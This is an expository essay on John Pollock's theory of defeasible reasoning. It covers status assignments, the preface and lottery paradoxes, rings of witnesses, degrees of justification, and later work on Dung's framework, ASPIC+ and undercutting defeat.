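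Each node in an inference graph can be marked defeated, marked undefeated or left unmarked, so a graph with *n* nodes has 3ⁿ possible markings. To avoid trying them all, OSCAR first assigns every mark that the premises determine. It then tries both marks on a node that is still undetermined, works out the consequences of each, and abandons any choice that leads to a contradiction.

### The author and the ticket holder

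Pollock says that much of his work on defeat came from trying to deal with the lottery paradox and with the paradox of the preface, which David Makinson introduced in 1965. In Pollock's version of the preface paradox, a careful man has written a book and is confident of every claim in it. A friend who works on probability tells him that a book so long and interesting almost certainly contains a falsehood. No claim looks weaker than the others, so the friend concludes that the man is not justified in believing any of them.

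If the friend were right, hardly any belief would be safe. Suppose colour vision is 99.9 per cent reliable. Among 10,000 independent colour judgments, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Every colour judgment belongs to some set of 10,000, so the friend's argument would count against all of them. It would equally count against any other kind of reason known to be less than perfect, such as having read something, which was Pollock's only reason for believing that Alaska exists.

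The argument against a particular claim in a book, say claim 1, has two stages. The first is that books of this kind nearly always contain a falsehood, so this one does. The second is that all the other claims are true, so the falsehood must be claim 1. Pollock replies that anyone who relies on the truth of the other claims at the second stage must also take it into account at the first. Among 10,000 colour judgments about which nothing more is known, an error is nearly certain, but given that 9,999 of them are correct, the probability of an error is only 0.1 per cent. This lower probability gives a subproperty defeater for the step from "such sets nearly always contain an error" to "this set contains an error".

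There is no such defeater in the lottery case. If 999,999 tickets lose, the remaining one is certain to win. Each ticket's losing makes it less likely that the others lose, which Pollock calls *negative relevance*. The claims in a book, by contrast, are normally independent of one another or support one another.

To show that this difference is enough, he works through a model with three claims. The friend's statistics support the conclusion that at least one claim is false. That conclusion, together with any two of the claims, entails the denial of the third. But any two claims also yield an undercutting defeater for the step from the statistics to the friend's conclusion. The possible assignments are easy to check:

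- If two claims were defeated, say 1 and 2, the denial of claim 1 would have to be undefeated. But it has claim 2 as a premise, so it cannot be.
- If only claim 1 were defeated, claims 2 and 3 would undercut the friend's conclusion. The denial of claim 1 would then be defeated, and nothing would be left to defeat claim 1.
- If no claim is defeated, the friend's conclusion and all three denials are defeated, and every mark agrees with the rules.

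So there is only one status assignment, and the same argument works for any larger number of claims. The author is justified in believing everything in his book, but a lottery ticket holder is not justified in believing that his ticket will lose.

He may also believe that the book contains no mistakes, which is much harder to accept. About ten errors are likely in 10,000 colour judgments, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. Pollock nevertheless holds that the conjunction is justified. In a footnote he suggests that the result seems paradoxical because people confuse a statistic about books in general with the probability that this book contains an error. He puts that probability at zero, since every claim in the book is warranted.

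Pollock's own argument about lottery tickets creates a problem for him here. Suppose someone offers, for one dollar, to pay a billion dollars if any of the 10,000 judgments is wrong. If a justified belief that a ticket will lose makes buying it irrational, a justified belief that all the judgments are right should make this bet irrational too. But the bet is almost certain to pay. Pollock could answer that bets should be based on probabilities, not beliefs, but then he would lose his reply to Kyburg. It is also odd that the author dismisses the friend's warning by relying on the book's other claims, since the warning was about those claims too.

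### Rings of witnesses

The gaps that helped with the elephant cause trouble in other cases. Suppose Albert says that Bob is unreliable, Bob says that Carole is, and Carole says that Albert is. Albert also says that it is raining. Pollock discusses a case of this form with different names for the speakers. If "Bob is unreliable" is undefeated, it undercuts Bob's charge against Carole. Carole's charge against Albert is then undefeated and undercuts Albert's charge against Bob, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that "Bob is unreliable" is defeated also leads to a contradiction. All three charges therefore stay unmarked, and so does "it is raining", because its only defeater is unmarked.

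One of the consequences Pollock draws from his definition, number (5), fails here. It states that a node is undefeated if and only if its immediate ancestors are undefeated and its defeaters are all defeated outright. Nobody disputes that Albert said it was raining, and the only defeater of the step to "it is raining" is "Albert is unreliable", which is defeated outright because no assignment marks it undefeated. By (5), "it is raining" should be undefeated, but by the definition it is defeated outright. Outright defeat was supposed to keep a node from blocking others, but an unmarked node can still do so. The elephant case is a counterexample for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Koons (2025), in *John Pollock's System*, has only "defeated" in place of "defeated outright", which makes (5) fail even for Smith and Jones. The principle becomes true if it requires every status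 assignment to *mark* the defeaters defeated.

Pollock said in 1994 that it should make no difference whether such a ring has an odd or an even number of members. In *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Prakken and Horty describe a case in which it does. They add a witness, Donald, who contradicts Albert about whether a suspect hit the victim. If the ring has only two members, Albert and Bob, who call each other unreliable, there are three status assignments:

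| Assignment | Bob is unreliable (Albert) | Albert is unreliable (Bob) | Suspect hit victim (Albert) | Suspect did not (Donald) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undefeated | defeated | undefeated | defeated |
| 2 | undefeated | defeated | defeated | undefeated |
| 3 | defeated | undefeated | defeated | undefeated |

Prakken and Horty count two, but all three obey the rules. Either way, Albert's and Donald's statements about the victim are both provisionally defeated, so the reasoner should believe neither.

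If Carole joins, the ring has three members, and none of their charges can be marked defeated or undefeated. "The suspect hit the victim" cannot be undefeated, because one of its defeaters is unmarked, but it can be defeated if Donald's statement is undefeated. The only status assignment is therefore one in which Donald's statement is undefeated. Whether the reasoner believes Donald thus depends on how many people are disputing one another's reliability.

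Bench-Capon's *Dilemmas and Paradoxes* defends this outcome in discussing Phan Minh Dung's preferred semantics, which treats rings in the same way. In an even ring, one can colour the arguments alternately red and blue and then accept all the red ones or all the blue ones, a choice Bench-Capon calls a dilemma. In an odd ring, two neighbouring arguments end up the same colour, and any attempt to accept an argument ends in rejecting it, as with the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). A witness in an odd ring is therefore discredited in every case, so he sees nothing strange in believing an outsider who contradicts that witness. In an even ring, one can consistently believe the witness, whose testimony then seriously challenges the outsider's.

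The comparison with the Liar fits Bench-Capon's witnesses better than it fits Albert, Bob and Carole. Each of Bench-Capon's three witnesses says that the next one's statement is *false*, and those statements cannot all have a truth value. Albert, Bob and Carole only call each other *unreliable*. An unreliable witness may be right by accident, so all three could be unreliable and all three charges true. Since that is not a paradox, the difference between two witnesses and three looks arbitrary again. Bench-Capon says his intuitions come mostly from legal argument, where somebody has to decide for one side or the other, and he grants that Pollock's different intuitions deserve respect.

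Unmarked nodes also bring back the problem of the train. In *Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems*, Caminada imagines that John and Mary disagree about whether someone has added sugar to a drink, and that each also claims to be unreliable. Neither statement about the sugar can then have a mark, so the argument from their contradiction is also unmarked and blocks an unrelated weather forecast.

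### The recursive semantics

Pollock replaced the definition in a 2009 chapter, *A Recursive Semantics for Defeasible Reasoning*. He no longer looked for consistent ways of marking the whole graph. To evaluate a node he broke the loops that run through it and asked what its defeaters would be worth without them. Wei and Prakken, in *An analysis of critical-link semantics with variable degrees of justification*, set out the steps for a version with degrees of justification. Without the degrees, the status of a node P in a graph G comes out as follows:

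1. Sort P's defeaters into those that depend on P, because a path of inference and defeat links leads from P to them, and those that do not.
2. Find the *critical* defeat links. A link is critical if it belongs to some minimal set of defeat links whose removal would cut every loop from P through one of its defeaters back to P.
3. Build a reduced graph by deleting the critical links and treating P's immediate ancestors as given. Every node that does not depend on P keeps the status it has in G.
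4. Count P as undefeated if its immediate ancestors are undefeated in G, its independent defeaters are defeated in G, and its dependent defeaters are defeated in the reduced graph.

The semantics is recursive because the same procedure determines the statuses in the reduced graph, which has fewer defeat links.

In the ring of three, the defeater for Albert's charge against Bob is Carole's charge against Albert, which itself depends on Albert's charge through Bob's charge against Carole. Cutting any one of the three defeat links breaks this loop, so all three are critical. With all three removed, nothing defeats Carole's charge, so it is undefeated in the reduced graph and Albert's charge is defeated in the full graph. The same holds for every member of a ring of any length. Albert and Donald then rebut each other about the victim, and the reasoner withholds belief whether the ring is odd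 or even. The elephant case no longer requires a gap either. With the loop cut, the combination that undercuts Robert's word is undefeated, so "the elephant looks pink" is defeated.

The drawback of these steps is that "Albert is unreliable", now simply defeated, has no force against anything else he says. If Albert adds that it is raining and nobody contradicts him, the reasoner should believe him under the new rules, although his reliability is still an open question. In 1994 Pollock had wanted the reasoner not to believe him. Wei and Prakken object to a similar result. In their example, two equally good witnesses disagree about whether the morning forecast predicted rain, and the afternoon forecast does predict it. The one witness's denial has no effect, under Pollock's new rules, on the conclusion that it will rain. Wei and Prakken think that a claim should keep some of its force when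 an equally strong claim opposes it.

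## Argument strength, formal argumentation and disputes about undercutting, 1995 to 2026

Pollock first developed the loop-cutting method of 2009 while working on arguments of unequal strength. The earlier examples mostly assumed that all arguments are equally strong, but on that assumption nobody could learn that anything had changed. Suppose a sign looks red at noon and blue an hour later. Temporal projection gives a reason to believe it is still red, while perception gives a reason to believe it is now blue. If these reasons were equally strong, they would defeat each other. Pollock solved this by having temporal projection weaken with time. If a property has probability ρ of lasting one minute, it has probability ρᵗ of lasting *t* minutes, so the newer observation gives the stronger reason.

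### The weakest link and the effect of weak defeaters

In *Cognitive Carpentry*, and again in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), Pollock holds that an argument is exactly as strong as its weakest link, whether that link is a poorly justified premise or a weak reason.

Pollock starts with deduction. If deduction always leads from justified beliefs to justified beliefs, then a conclusion is at least as justified as its least justified premise, however many premises there are. To extend this to defeasible arguments, he imagines someone who supposes P, infers Q by a prima facie reason, and concludes "if P then Q". This argument has no premises, so its strength must be that of the reason. One can rewrite any defeasible argument so that its defeasible steps all take this form and the rest is deduction. The rule for deduction then applies to the whole argument.

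In 1995 Pollock held that a defeater at least as strong as its target defeated it, and that a weaker one had no effect. He later replaced the second half of this rule with the view that a weaker defeater *diminishes* the justification of its target. In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010), he imagines that Jones, a professional forecaster who is right 90 per cent of the time, predicts rain. Smith, who goes by whether his bunion hurts and is right 80 per cent of the time, predicts that it will stay dry. Under the 1995 rule, one should believe Jones as firmly as if Smith had made no prediction, even if Smith were right 89 per cent of the time.

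To find out by how much, he considered a conclusion with support of strength *x* and opposition of strength *y*. He assumed that opposition of zero leaves *x* unchanged, that opposition as strong as *x* leaves nothing, and that raising both by the same amount makes no difference. Only subtraction satisfies all three, so the result is *x* − *y*, or zero if *y* is the larger. Probabilities themselves are a poor scale for this subtraction, so he measured the strength of a statistical syllogism with probability *r* as

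log(*r* / (1 − *r*)), for *r* ≥ 0.5.

On this scale, Jones's forecast has strength log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, and Smith's has strength log(0.8/0.2) = log 4. The difference is log 2.25, the strength of a reason with probability 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. If Smith were right 89 per cent of the time, the result would be about 0.53. These results fit Pollock's judgment that one is weakly justified in expecting rain in the first case and not justified in the second.

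Pollock's original examples were biased lotteries. In one, ticket 1 has a one in a million chance of winning and each of nine other tickets has a chance of about one in nine. The argument that ticket 1 will win relies on the other nine losing, and each of them has a probability of only about 0.89 of losing. Subtracting the strength of this weak opposing argument leaves the belief that ticket 1 will lose with a strength equivalent to a probability of 0.999992. In the other lottery, ticket 1 has the same chance, but every other ticket has a chance of 11 in a million. (Pollock says that this lottery has 10,000 tickets, but the chances add up to one only if there are about 90,900.) The opposing argument is now much stronger, and the belief's strength falls to the equivalent of 0.917, which Pollock considers too low for belief.

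The exact figures depend on the scale. Pollock first published a different scale, log(0.5) − log(1 − *r*), but dropped it because he calculated that it could lead to an impossible probability of −4.5. That result comes from a reversed sign. The old scale also works and gives about 0.95 in the second lottery.

### Defeaters combine, but supporting arguments do not

Two defeaters that are each too weak to defeat a conclusion alone can sometimes defeat it together, which Pollock calls collaborative defeat. For example, an actuary is pricing car insurance for a driver named Helen. Female drivers have a 3 per cent chance of an accident within a year, and reckless female drivers have a 10 per cent chance. The actuary should use the 10 per cent figure but has better evidence that Helen is female than that she is reckless.

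Suppose the argument for 3 per cent has strength 5, and every argument that relies on Helen's recklessness has strength 4. Her recklessness supports both a rebutting defeater, the 10 per cent figure, and an undercutting defeater, that the figure for female drivers in general is not a good guide to a reckless driver. Either defeater alone would reduce the strength of the 3 per cent conclusion from 5 to 1 without defeating it. Pollock's rules subtract both, and 5 − 4 − 4 is below zero, so the conclusion is defeated. The argument for 10 per cent is weakened only by the strength that the argument for 3 per cent retains after undercutting, so it keeps a strength of 4 − (5 − 4) = 3.

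By contrast, when several arguments support a conclusion, Pollock gives it only the strength of the strongest one. Two people who both report rain are more convincing than one, which seems to contradict this. Pollock replies that people know how often a claim is true when two speakers make it, and that this knowledge supplies a third, stronger argument. Sometimes a claim is less likely to be true when two speakers make it than when one does. Bill and Stew, for example, are each reliable alone but like to play jokes together, so when both report rain in Tucson in June, it is wise to doubt them.

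Pollock admits that medical cases are harder. Herman's symptoms suggest lactose intolerance with probability 0.6. One positive test would raise this to 0.7 and a different one would raise it to 0.75, but nobody has studied patients who test positive on both. Most people would still think that two positive results are stronger evidence than one. Pollock objects that a rule for adding arguments would have to recognize when two arguments are really the same, for instance when one derives P from "P and Q" and the other derives it from "Q and P". No quick procedure can do this in general. That is a difficulty for a general rule, but it doesn't explain Herman's case, where the two tests plainly give different arguments.

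Pollock remained unsure of the revision. In 2007 he wrote that it "or a minor variation of it may be correct" and that he had not yet built it into OSCAR, according to *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. In 2010 he endorsed his rule for weak defeaters "at least provisionally".

### Should justification work like probability?

Bayesians hold that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and change by conditioning on new evidence. Pollock's simplest objection is that every necessary truth has probability 1 under these laws. If justification obeyed these laws, everyone would have been completely justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it.

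A Bayesian can answer that the laws of probability describe an ideal reasoner who sees every logical consequence at once. Pollock's notion of warrant is similarly idealized, since a proposition is warranted if it would be undefeated after all possible reasoning. A proof of the theorem was always possible, so the theorem was warranted in this sense even before anyone proved it. The objection therefore counts against probability as an account of what people are justified in believing at a given moment, but not as an account of ideal reasoning.

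Pollock's other main objection concerns arguments with many premises. The probability that all of the pollster's 100 notes are right, for example, is only about 0.37. His other example is an engineer building a bridge, who does not hesitate to calculate the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements.

But the engineer does not need every measurement to be exactly right. If she adds up 100 lengths, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1 millimetre, many of the errors cancel and the total has a standard deviation of only 10 millimetres. With 30 millimetres of play in either direction, the girder will fit about 99.7 per cent of the time. Her confidence is therefore compatible with probability theory. Engineers also sometimes track accumulating doubt explicitly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns structured arguments that an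 AI system is safe, describes two ways to calculate confidence in the main claim: multiplying probabilities or adding up doubts. With Pollock's 100 premises, multiplying would give a confidence of 0.37, and adding up the doubts would give 0.

In 2010 Pollock added a computational argument against multiplying degrees of justification. To multiply them, a reasoner must know which beliefs are independent. "P and P" should be no less justified than P, and the same goes for less obvious repetitions. Detecting them all would require deciding whether any two statements are logically equivalent, which no program can do. Pollock held that a degree of justification is the value a reasoner's background processing assigns, so a degree that it cannot compute does not exist. Bayesians reject this premise because they treat probability as a standard that real reasoners approximate.

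Pollock's scale is also closer to Bayesianism than his arguments suggest. Suppose a Bayesian starts with even odds of rain and treats Jones and Smith as independent. Jones's forecast multiplies the odds of rain by 9 and Smith's divides them by 4, which gives 2.25 to 1, or 0.69 again. If both men predict rain, however, the Bayesian multiplies 9 by 4 and reaches 0.97, while Pollock stays at 0.9 unless he has statistics about their joint forecasts. It is hard to see why opposing evidence should weaken a conclusion if further supporting evidence doesn't strengthen it. In both lotteries, ticket 1 has a 0.999999 chance of losing, so a Bayesian would be equally confident that it will lose and would accept the same bets.

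### Spohn's objection

In *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2002) compared Pollock's theory with his own, which also avoids probabilities. His ranking functions grade disbelief. Rank 0 means that one does not disbelieve a proposition, higher ranks mean firmer disbelief, and believing a proposition means giving its negation a rank above 0. "A or B" has the lower of the ranks of A and B. Since denying "P and Q" means saying that P is false or Q is false, one believes a conjunction as firmly as its weaker half. Spohn therefore accepts the weakest-link rule for the premises of a deduction.

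He rejects it for chains of defeasible reasons. Suppose that B has probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false, and that C depends on B in the same way. Each link makes a difference of 0.8 in probability. But A raises the probability of C only from 0.18 to 0.82, a difference of 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. After ten such links, the difference would be about 0.11. Under Pollock's rule, however, a chain of ten equally strong steps is as strong as a single step.

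Spohn also criticizes Pollock's rule against adding up supporting arguments. He argues that if two witnesses are less credible together than one of them is alone, the rule would have us rely on the better witness and ignore their lower joint credibility. Pollock can answer this, because the lower joint probability is a subproperty defeater for each witness's argument. He has less to say about the usual case, in which two witnesses who agree are more credible than either alone. In Spohn's theory, the combined strength of two reasons is the strength of one plus the strength of the other given the first.

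Spohn's main complaint is that Pollock lacks an independent standard for judging his rules. In Pollock's theory, warrant is whatever the rules eventually produce, so one cannot ask whether they produce the right result. Spohn compares this with early modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, in which many axioms looked plausible but nobody understood how they fitted together until a semantics was available. Pollock and his co-author Joe Cruz held that norms of reasoning must be procedures a person can follow, like the norms for riding a bicycle. Spohn replies that "Build a bike!" is also a norm, and that it gives the many procedures for building a bike their purpose.

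Pollock had a standard of a kind, since he tested his rules against judgments about cases and changed the rules when they failed. This works only when people's judgments agree. In his own version of the disputed forecast case, he had "some inclination" to believe the second forecast, as his revised theory recommends, but participants at a workshop on defeasible reasoning at the University of Georgia reached no consensus.

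### Dung's framework and ASPIC+

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory of argumentation that ignores how arguments are built. A framework consists only of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Different semantics then select arguments that a reasoner can accept together:

- The **grounded** semantics starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. It adds any argument whose attackers they all attack, and repeats this until there is nothing to add.
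- The **preferred** semantics looks for sets of arguments that do not attack one another, that counter every attack on a member, and that cannot be made any larger.

Dung proved that Pollock's level rule of 1987 gives the same results as the grounded semantics, provided that no argument is self-defeating. Level 1 contains only the arguments that nothing attacks. An argument is in at level *n* + 2 if every argument that attacks it is attacked by an argument that is in at level *n*, so the odd-numbered levels repeat Dung's procedure round by round. Hadassa Jakobovits later proved that Pollock's 1994 status assignments correspond to the preferred semantics. A conclusion that is undefeated in Pollock's sense belongs to every preferred set.

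Dung's framework records that one argument attacks another but not how, so it cannot express Pollock's distinction by itself. ASPIC+, which Henry Prakken and others developed, adds the missing structure by building arguments from strict and defeasible rules. It then works out the attacks between them and applies one of Dung's semantics. Every defeasible rule has a name. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) says that an argument undercuts another if its conclusion is contrary to the name of a rule the other uses. If *look* names the rule "x looks red, so x is red", then an argument from the red lamps concludes "not *look*".

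ASPIC+ also keeps rebutting and adds *undermining*, an attack on a premise, such as the discovery that one of the white "swans" was a goose. Pollock left such attacks out because he wanted to know what follows defeasibly from a consistent body of information. In ASPIC+, undercutting attacks succeed regardless of the arguments' relative strength, whereas Pollock required an undercutting defeater to be strong enough.

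Some logicians go further and treat all argument as deduction from uncertain premises, so that every attack is an attack on a premise. Prakken and Horty object with a standard example. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. These premises can all be true, so someone unsure whether Nixon was a pacifist has no reason to reject any of them.

Researchers still use Pollock's two kinds of defeater. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) combines undercutting with a generalized form of rebutting, in which an argument can jointly deny several of another's conclusions. In *ArgGYM* (2026), a test for AI models, the model must explain why a claim in an artificially generated theory is not justified by finding where each line of support fails and naming the premise, rule or conclusion under attack.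 *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has AI systems criticize one another and state whether each attack is undermining, undercutting or rebutting. It applies the terms loosely, since its list of undermining attacks includes the objection that a position has morally troubling consequences.

### Can deductive arguments be defeasible?

*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020), a Slovak paper in the journal *Filozofia*, presents counterexamples to deductive arguments that play much the same role as rebutting and undercutting defeaters. It concludes that Pollock's theory faces a dilemma. Either the theory covers only some defeasible arguments, or the definition of "defeasible" must widen to include deductive ones, which may leave no non-defeasible arguments.

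Under Pollock's test for deductive steps, an attack on the conclusion of a valid argument is always an attack on a premise, not on the step itself, as in the example of the whales. An undercutting attack on a valid step also fails, because Pollock requires an undercutting defeater to be a reason for denying that the premises would be true only if the conclusion were. When the premises entail the conclusion, this denial is always false. Pollock can therefore accept the first option. His theory does not cover every way of criticizing an argument, but ASPIC+ adds attacks on premises without treating deduction as defeasible.

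In a harder case, an expert colleague wrongly tells a mathematician that her long, valid proof contains a mistake. It seems reasonable for her to doubt the theorem while still accepting all her premises. Pollock could reply that she relies on her memory of having checked the earlier steps, and that this memory is a defeasible reason. That reply does not help with a one-step inference that she can take in at a glance.

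### Does an undercutting defeater need help?

Epistemologists have also objected to Pollock's definition of undercutting. In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon argues that meeting the definition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a belief to be undercut.

To support the first claim, Sturgeon imagines a woman who sorts objects on a conveyor belt into two varieties. She believes she tells them apart by sight, but she does it by smell. Someone she trusts tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is having random hallucinations of smell. She now has a reason to deny that an object would smell as it does only if it belonged to the first variety. By Pollock's definition, this undercuts her judgment. But she thinks smell has nothing to do with her judgment, and he holds that she is rational to keep it.

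To support the second claim, Sturgeon describes someone who assumes, without any reason, that things might look as they do even if they were otherwise. Something looks red to her, and she concludes that it is red. Sturgeon thinks she should not draw this conclusion, although she has no reason for her assumption and so no undercutting defeater in Pollock's sense.

He proposes instead that learning that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief exactly when the person is committed to a link between the belief and that source. A rebutting defeater requires no such commitment. To argue that people routinely have these commitments, he borrows an unpublished example from Dorothy Edgington. A burglar plans to look for an alarm and to break in only if he sees none. Before he looks, he thinks that whether he breaks in depends on whether there is an alarm. Once he has seen one, he expects to stay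 out, even supposing that his eyes deceived him. The burglar has registered that his belief about the house comes from looking, and the alarm could influence him only through what he sees.

In *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, Casullo (2018) replies to an earlier version of the challenge. He denies that Sturgeon has found a counterexample in either direction, argues that Sturgeon's account is both too strong and too weak, and rejects the claim that the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways. Melis (2014) is closer to Sturgeon. In *Understanding Undermining Defeat*, he holds that undercutting defeaters lead people to reflect on how they formed a belief, while rebutting defeaters need not.

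One can defend Pollock's verdict on the conveyor belt by separating what the woman's evidence supports from how reasonably she behaves. Once she has heard about her nose, the smell no longer supports her judgment, and she keeps the judgment only because she is wrong about what it is based on. That mistake may excuse her for keeping it, but the smell still doesn't support it. Tiozzo (2024), in *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, argues along similar lines that a belief can fail to be rational in more than one way, and that whether undercutting requires a view about the source depends on what is being defeated.

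The case of the groundless assumption depends on whether an unjustified belief can defeat a justified one. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, say that it cannot, and they read Pollock as holding that defeat depends on evidence. *A defense of doxastic defeaters* argues that it can, distinguishing between responding correctly to one's reasons and having attitudes that fit together. It also acknowledges the awkward consequence that an irresponsible person could protect a belief by making up a defeater for whatever threatens it.

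Another approach defines undercutting by its effect on degrees of belief. For Spohn, A is a reason for B if B is more credible given A than given not-A. C is a rebutting defeater if it makes B less credible, and an undercutting defeater if A no longer makes B more credible once C is given. Suppose that half the vases in a shop are red and that looks are right 95 per cent of the time in daylight. A vase that looks red is red with probability 0.95. Learning that red lamps make every vase look red lowers the probability to 0.5, its value before anyone looked. On these definitions, one fact can be both kinds of defeater. If the shop puts red lamps mainly over its white vases, learning that a vase is under a red lamp undercuts its red look as a reason and also makes it less likely to be red.

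Spohn's definition goes wrong when other evidence settles the question. Suppose that in ordinary daylight the shop's records prove that the vase is red. Its look can no longer raise the probability that it is red, so by Spohn's definition the records undercut the look. Yet the records give no reason to doubt the connection between look and colour. Pollock's definition correctly implies that the records are not an undercutter, because it is still true that the vase would not look red unless it were.
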